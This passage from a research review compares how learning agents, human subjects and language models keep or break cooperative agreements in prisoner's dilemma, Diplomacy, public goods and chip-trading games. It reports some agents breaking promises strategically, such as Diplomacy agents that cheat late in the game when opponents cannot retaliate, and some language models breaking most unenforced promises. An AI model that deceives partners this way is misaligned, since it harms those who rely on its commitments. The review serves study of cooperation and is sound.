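| **Low** | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 | 1.470 to 1.483 |
| **Medium** | −85.57 to −85.25 | None | 0.19 to 0.83 | 1.467 to 1.473 |
| **High** | −88.53 to −85.71 | None | 0.00 to 0.32 | 1.467 to 1.476 |

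Without penalties, the agents did worse than the −87.12 they would have got from equal effort. Even with a low penalty they did better than that, although they still broke some commitments. With a medium penalty they broke none. With a high penalty they also kept their commitments, but they avoided ambitious ones, and in the worst run their total reward fell almost to the level without penalties.

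It may seem odd that a high penalty should put off an agent that intends to keep its promises. One possible reason is that learning agents make mistakes, especially early in training when they are still exploring. Suppose each player that has agreed to (C, C) still defects by accident with probability m. With certain detection, its average payoff is

−1 − m − mF

Accepting the agreement is better than the −2 from disagreement only if the fine F is below 1/m − 1, where m is the probability that a player slips. If players slip 10% of the time, a fine between 1 and 9 deters deliberate breaches and leaves the agreement worth accepting. At 30%, the range narrows to between 1 and about 2.3, and at 50% no fine does both. Agents that face a high fine while still acting almost at random could therefore learn to refuse agreements and never discover that they could have kept them.

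Compensation would avoid this problem if both players were equally prone to mistakes, because the payments would cancel out on average. In the climate experiment, the penalties went to nobody. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues didn't test compensation or a penalty that starts low and rises during training.

The experiment is small, and the ranges for accepted effort overlap. Peak warming was also about as low under the high penalty as under the medium one, so agents that promised less didn't necessarily do less about the climate. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and note that real climate agreements such as the Paris Agreement rely more on transparency and reputation than on central penalties.

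### Retaliation without a referee

Players who meet repeatedly can punish a breach themselves. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found that the most successful players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma proposed an agreement, cooperated under it, and defected in all remaining rounds if their partner broke it. A single agreement can cover many rounds, so a high arrangement cost does less harm than in a one-round game.

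Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied retaliation in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate before each move. Pairs of agents agreed either to leave each other's territory alone or to make specific moves on the next turn. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

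The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. The most effective of these assumed their partners would keep the agreement and chose the best response to that. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against cheats. One agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with it, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other retaliated by choosing moves that raised its own chance of winning and lowered the cheat's, giving the two equal weight. When most players retaliated this way, cheats won less often than the retaliators.

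A more careful agent could still profit from cheating. It was tuned to break its agreements only when the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to respond effectively. Against six retaliating agents, it kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. When it cheated, it waited on average until turn 82 of about 101 in one version of the game and turn 93 of about 110 in the other.

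Retaliation acts as a fine that shrinks as the game nears its end, because less time is left to impose it. Once the fine is smaller than the gain from cheating, the agreement no longer holds, just as the threat of later defection fails in a known last round.

Retaliating also puts the retaliating agent at a disadvantage, since it uses some of its moves to hurt the cheat instead of trying to win. Kramár and colleagues found that agents that could keep learning would have some incentive to stop retaliating, or to start breaking agreements themselves. They describe a population of retaliating agents as only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, or tracking reputations, might make honesty more stable.

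## Do people and language models accept and reject in the same way?

People had played a game very similar to the Markov commitment game years before anyone trained agents on it. Between 2009 and 2011, Saijo and colleagues recruited 200 people at Osaka University to test the approval mechanism and some alternatives. Under this mechanism, either player can veto the other's choice, and a veto gives both players the payoff from mutual defection.

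Players have no more choices to make after a veto, unlike after a failed vote in the Markov commitment game. The experiments can therefore show whether people accept mutual cooperation and refuse exploitation, but not whether they defect after a plan has failed. Subjects are also asked to approve the other player's choice rather than vote on a joint proposal, but they can see both choices by then, so the decision is the same. In one session, subjects voted on the pair of choices instead, in case the wording mattered.

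### Cooperation with and without a veto

Each session had 20 subjects. In the main sessions they played 19 rounds, always with a new partner, and they couldn't talk to one another.

| Second stage of the game | Sessions | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **None (ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma)** | 1 | 7.9% |
| **Approve or reject the other's choice** | 3 | 93.2% |
| **Vote on the pair of choices** | 1 | 95.8% |

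The last two rates exclude cooperative choices that a rejection cancelled.

In the ordinary game, none of the 190 pairs reached mutual cooperation. With the veto, the cooperation rate was already 90% in the first round. Another group of 20 played the veto game only once, and all of them chose to cooperate and approved. In a single round of the ordinary game, 2 out of 20 chose to cooperate.

People didn't need practice to find the solution, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained their agents on more than a million games. Many subjects seem to have worked it out by backward induction. An economics student who didn't know the study's purpose read what 80 subjects had written about their decisions. The student judged that 46 of them had fully described reasoning back from the second stage, comparing the payoffs from approving and rejecting, and assuming that the other player thought the same way.

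Cooperation depended more on whether players had a veto than on who was playing. Saijo and colleagues describe a follow-up in which 22 subjects cooperated 91.8% of the time over ten rounds with the veto, then 9.1% of the time over ten rounds without it. Another 22 subjects played in the opposite order and went from 7.7% to 90.9%. The veto also had to affect the outcome. When players in an earlier experiment by López-Pérez and Vorsatz could only express approval or disapproval, just 22% to 38% cooperated.

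Payments worked less well than vetoes. In three more sessions, before playing, subjects could offer to pay each other for cooperating. They cooperated 75.2% of the time, rising from 64.3% in the first five rounds to 82.0% in the last five. A player in this experiment gains 3 points by defecting instead of cooperating, so an offer of 3 points leaves the other player indifferent between the two. The average offer was about 3.5 points.

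The veto has also worked in other games. *Mate Choice Mechanism for Solving a Quasi-Dilemma* (2015) reports success with people in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs differ between the players. In a public goods experiment by Masuda, Okano and Saijo, contributions averaged 94.9% under a variant called the minimum approval mechanism. These average results don't show how people respond to an exploitative choice. Voting can also reduce efficiency, as a unanimity rule did in a 1988 public goods experiment by Banks, Plott and Porter that Saijo and colleagues cite.

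### How people voted

Saijo and colleagues recorded every vote in the four main sessions with a veto or a vote, so their data show directly what people accept and refuse. The 760 pairs divide as follows:

| Choices (own action, partner's action) | Best vote | Trained DCL agents | People who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | Yes | Yes | 1,432 of 1,438 |
| **(D, C)** | Yes | Yes | 36 of 40 |
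| **(C, D)** | No | No | 1 of 40 |
| **(D, D)** | Either | Not stated | 2 of 2 |

People followed the same pattern as the trained agents. They accepted mutual cooperation more than 99% of the time, and cooperators facing a defector used the veto in 39 of 40 cases. In the remaining case, the cooperator was apparently thinking of the players' combined payoff, which is higher when one player exploits the other than when both defect.

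One acceptance in 40 is an error rate of 2.5%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Unequal pairs were rare because nearly everyone cooperated, so rare proposals are a problem in experiments with people too.

No subject faced a program that always defected. The formula for a trained agent's average payoff against a committed defector gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose people accept (C, D) 2.5% of the time and, after a failed plan, cooperate as often as they did in the ordinary game, which was 7.9% of the time. On the payoff scale used here, they would average

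−2 − 0.025 − 0.975 × 0.079 ≈ −2.10

Most of the loss below −2 would come from cooperating after a disagreement, which the approval mechanism never tests. The estimate could easily be wrong, because someone who has just vetoed a defector may be less willing to cooperate than someone starting a new round.

### Self-interest, reciprocity and fairness

Players may veto exploitation out of self-interest or because they follow a norm of reciprocity, approving cooperators and rejecting defectors. Both motives produce the same votes in every row of the table except the last, (D, D), which only one pair chose.

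People's explanations point mainly to self-interest. A second reader, who also didn't know the purpose of the study, classified the reasons subjects wrote down during play. Leaving out notes that fitted no category, she attributed 71% to self-interest, 26% to a dislike of unequal outcomes and 3% to reciprocity, though she found the short notes hard to judge. In the questionnaires subjects completed afterwards, the shares were 86% for self-interest and 14% for a dislike of inequality.

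Four of the 40 defectors vetoed an outcome in their own favour. That fits a dislike of inequality, since they gave up 7 points and protected a partner who would have lost 3. All four vetoes were unnecessary, because the cooperator had vetoed too. Saijo and colleagues estimate from the pattern of votes that inequality aversion explains 10% to 11% of behaviour, and self-interest or reciprocity 88% to 90%. The trained DCL agents have no aversion to inequality, because their rewards don't include the partner's payoff.

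The experiment allowed only C and D, so it couldn't test the harder case of an unfair plan that is still better than disagreement. A self-interested player should accept −1.5 when the alternative is −2, but a player who dislikes inequality might prefer −2 for both. Two players who vote the same way on (C, D) could therefore respond very differently to a partner who offers to cooperate only three-quarters of the way.

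### Four mechanisms for language models

Language models can read the rules of a game and play it without any training on that game, much as people do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to compare several ways of supporting cooperation. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning mode. All but GPT-4o were from 2025.

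The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other social dilemmas. They were instructed to maximize their own points, and the actions had neutral labels to make the models less likely to repeat well-known strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were 2, 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting 3 from each gives the payoffs used in this report.

Tewolde and colleagues added one of these mechanisms at a time:

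- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Each model proposes a mediator with a published plan. The models vote on which one to use, and each then decides whether to let it act on its behalf.
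- **Contracts:** Each model proposes payments that depend on the players' actions. The models vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff shows how often the models cooperated. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so the average payoff is −2 plus the share of cooperative actions. Payments between players cancel out and don't affect this average. The table gives the cooperation rates implied by the reported payoffs. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

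| Mechanism | Average payoff | Implied cooperation rate | Implied rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | −1.90 | 10% | 0% |
| **Repetition** | −1.23 | 77% | 98% |
| **Reputation** | −1.59 | 41% | Not applicable |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | −1.64 | 36% | Not applicable |
| **Mediation** | −1.17 | 83% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | −1.16 | 84% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the models cooperated about as rarely as the subjects in Osaka. Most of that cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, while the newer models almost never did. With mediation or contracts, the models' cooperation rate was fairly close to the 93% that people reached with a veto. Contracts also did best across all four games, followed by mediation.

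Under the mechanisms, selection favoured cooperation because the models that did badly were mostly those that used the mechanisms badly. Without a mechanism, selection removed the models that cooperated. Unlike the people, the models almost never mentioned a dislike of inequality when they explained their decisions. This may be because they were told to maximize their own points, so we can infer little from the comparison about what they would do under other instructions.

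### Where the models went wrong

Mediation failed mainly because some models didn't use it. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still randomised its choice to remain unpredictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged −1.69 with mediation, while Claude averaged −0.92. A player can average more than −1 only if some partners cooperate while it defects, or while a mediator defects on its behalf. So Claude sometimes gained at the expense of partners that cooperated without protection, as a trained DCL agent would.

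Some of the mediators and contracts were faulty too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and one other game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The vote helped filter out the rest, since the players needed only one well-designed proposal.

The models defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought a player little benefit. The models also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds or when the game was likely to end sooner, although a shorter expected future should have made cooperation less attractive.

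### Did the models refuse bad deals?

Tewolde and colleagues report how many votes each proposal received and how often the models accepted the winner. They don't separate proposals that would have exploited the voter from those that would have benefited it, so the acceptance rates can't show whether a model refuses exploitation or accepts most proposals.

One result suggests that Claude sometimes failed to refuse bad contracts. In the public goods game, a player who contributes nothing and signs nothing gets at least 1 point, but Claude averaged only 0.85 when contracts were available. Gemini and Qwen averaged more than 1.5, the score each player gets if all three contribute. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. The uncertainty on Claude's average is large (±0.62), so a few very bad contracts could have produced the result.

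The models played only one another, never a program that always defected. They often defected after a partner defected, which suggests that they would limit their losses against such a program, but partners changed every round in those games. Earlier models may have been easier to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues cite Fontana and colleagues (2025), who found those models more forgiving than people and less likely to retaliate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

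Akata and colleagues (2025) tested language models in various repeated two-action games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) evaluated them in open-source games, where players can read each other's programs. Tewolde and colleagues left open-source games for future work, so *CoopEval* doesn't show whether conditional programs would protect a model better than a mediator or a contract.

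A researcher could easily compare a language model directly with DCL agents by describing the Markov commitment game to the model, showing it each of the four joint proposals many times, and counting its yes votes. The researcher could also ask it for an action after a failed vote to estimate the remaining probability needed for the worst-case payoff formula. Showing every proposal equally often would avoid the shortage of unequal pairs in the Osaka data.

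### Contracts in code and in words

Players in the Markov commitment game vote on definite actions, so what they have agreed is unambiguous. Negotiated agreements can be less clear. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied how much the form of a contract matters.

Two players start in one corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and one who fails gets nothing. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they can break these promises.

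Before playing, the two can also negotiate a contract that lists squares each will pay for:

- **A formal contract** turns the agreement into a short piece of structured data, which both players have to accept. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero.
- **A natural-language contract** keeps the negotiation as it was. Whenever a player wants to move, another language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that square. If it does, the game transfers the chip.

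Both kinds of contract are therefore binding, and they differ in who interprets the terms and when.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 of these, neither player could finish without the other's help, and the results were as follows:

| | No contract | Formal contract | Natural-language contract |
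|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which both players finished** | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| **Further promises proposed per game** | Not stated | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| **Further promises accepted per game** | Not stated | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Natural-language contracts were worse than no contract, although the judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. Natural-language and formal contracts both covered an average of 2.6 squares, while the players needed 4 between them, so they had to make further deals during play. With a natural-language contract, they proposed and accepted fewer deals. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under formal contracts. The models appear to have overestimated how much their agreement covered, so they refused help they still needed.

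### Keeping promises and accepting contracts

The promises made during play show what the models do when nothing enforces an agreement. The first column of figures below comes from games without a contract.

| Model | Promises broken | Formal contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 73% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 54% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 13% | 91% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 53% | 91% |
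| **Qwen3-235B** | 39% | 86% |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 94% | 82% |

Some of these breaches may have been unintentional, because a promise also counts as broken if the player has run out of the right chips. Even so, the models differ enough in how often they keep promises to matter to anyone relying on them. Haiku kept nearly all its promises and was the most reluctant to sign contracts, while Qwen3-30B signed readily but broke almost every unenforced promise.

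A player that controls both squares next to the goal has a reason to cheat, because it can get the help it needs and then refuse to let its partner through. On such boards, the controlling player broke its promise at those squares 30% of the time. This fell to 21% under a third type of contract, in which players agree to share the points they get for finishing. Under this contract, the controlling player also gains when its partner finishes, which rewards it for cooperating.

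### Unequal bargaining positions

On half of the boards, the stronger player could finish alone and score 70 points, while the weaker player couldn't finish alone and would score nothing without an agreement. Formal contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have done alone on only 6% of these boards.

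The stronger player didn't necessarily accept bad deals. If each player pays for one of the other's moves, the stronger player still finishes with 70 points, so it has no reason to either accept or refuse. It could have asked for more, since the weaker player would gain from almost any deal that got it to the goal. But in 49% of the formal contracts on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

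Contracts that shared points were often much less equal. On 39% of the unequal boards (74% for the two Qwen models), the contract had only one player receive points from the other. A weaker player can rationally accept such a contract, just as an agent can accept a plan in which its partner sometimes defects. With GPT-4.1, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points from the contract when the players could see each other's positions, and 5.1 when they could not. A player can demand the most its partner will accept only if it knows what the partner would get without a deal.

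Wyse and colleagues also counted bad trades in a version of the game where players exchanged chips directly. They defined a bad trade as one that brought no benefit to a player who didn't need to trade. The two Llama models made such trades much more often than the others, despite instructions to act selfishly. Counting bad trades comes closer to measuring the refusal of bad offers than an acceptance rate does, but the count includes trades that break even. Because every model played a copy of itself, the Llama models never faced an opponent that set out to exploit them.
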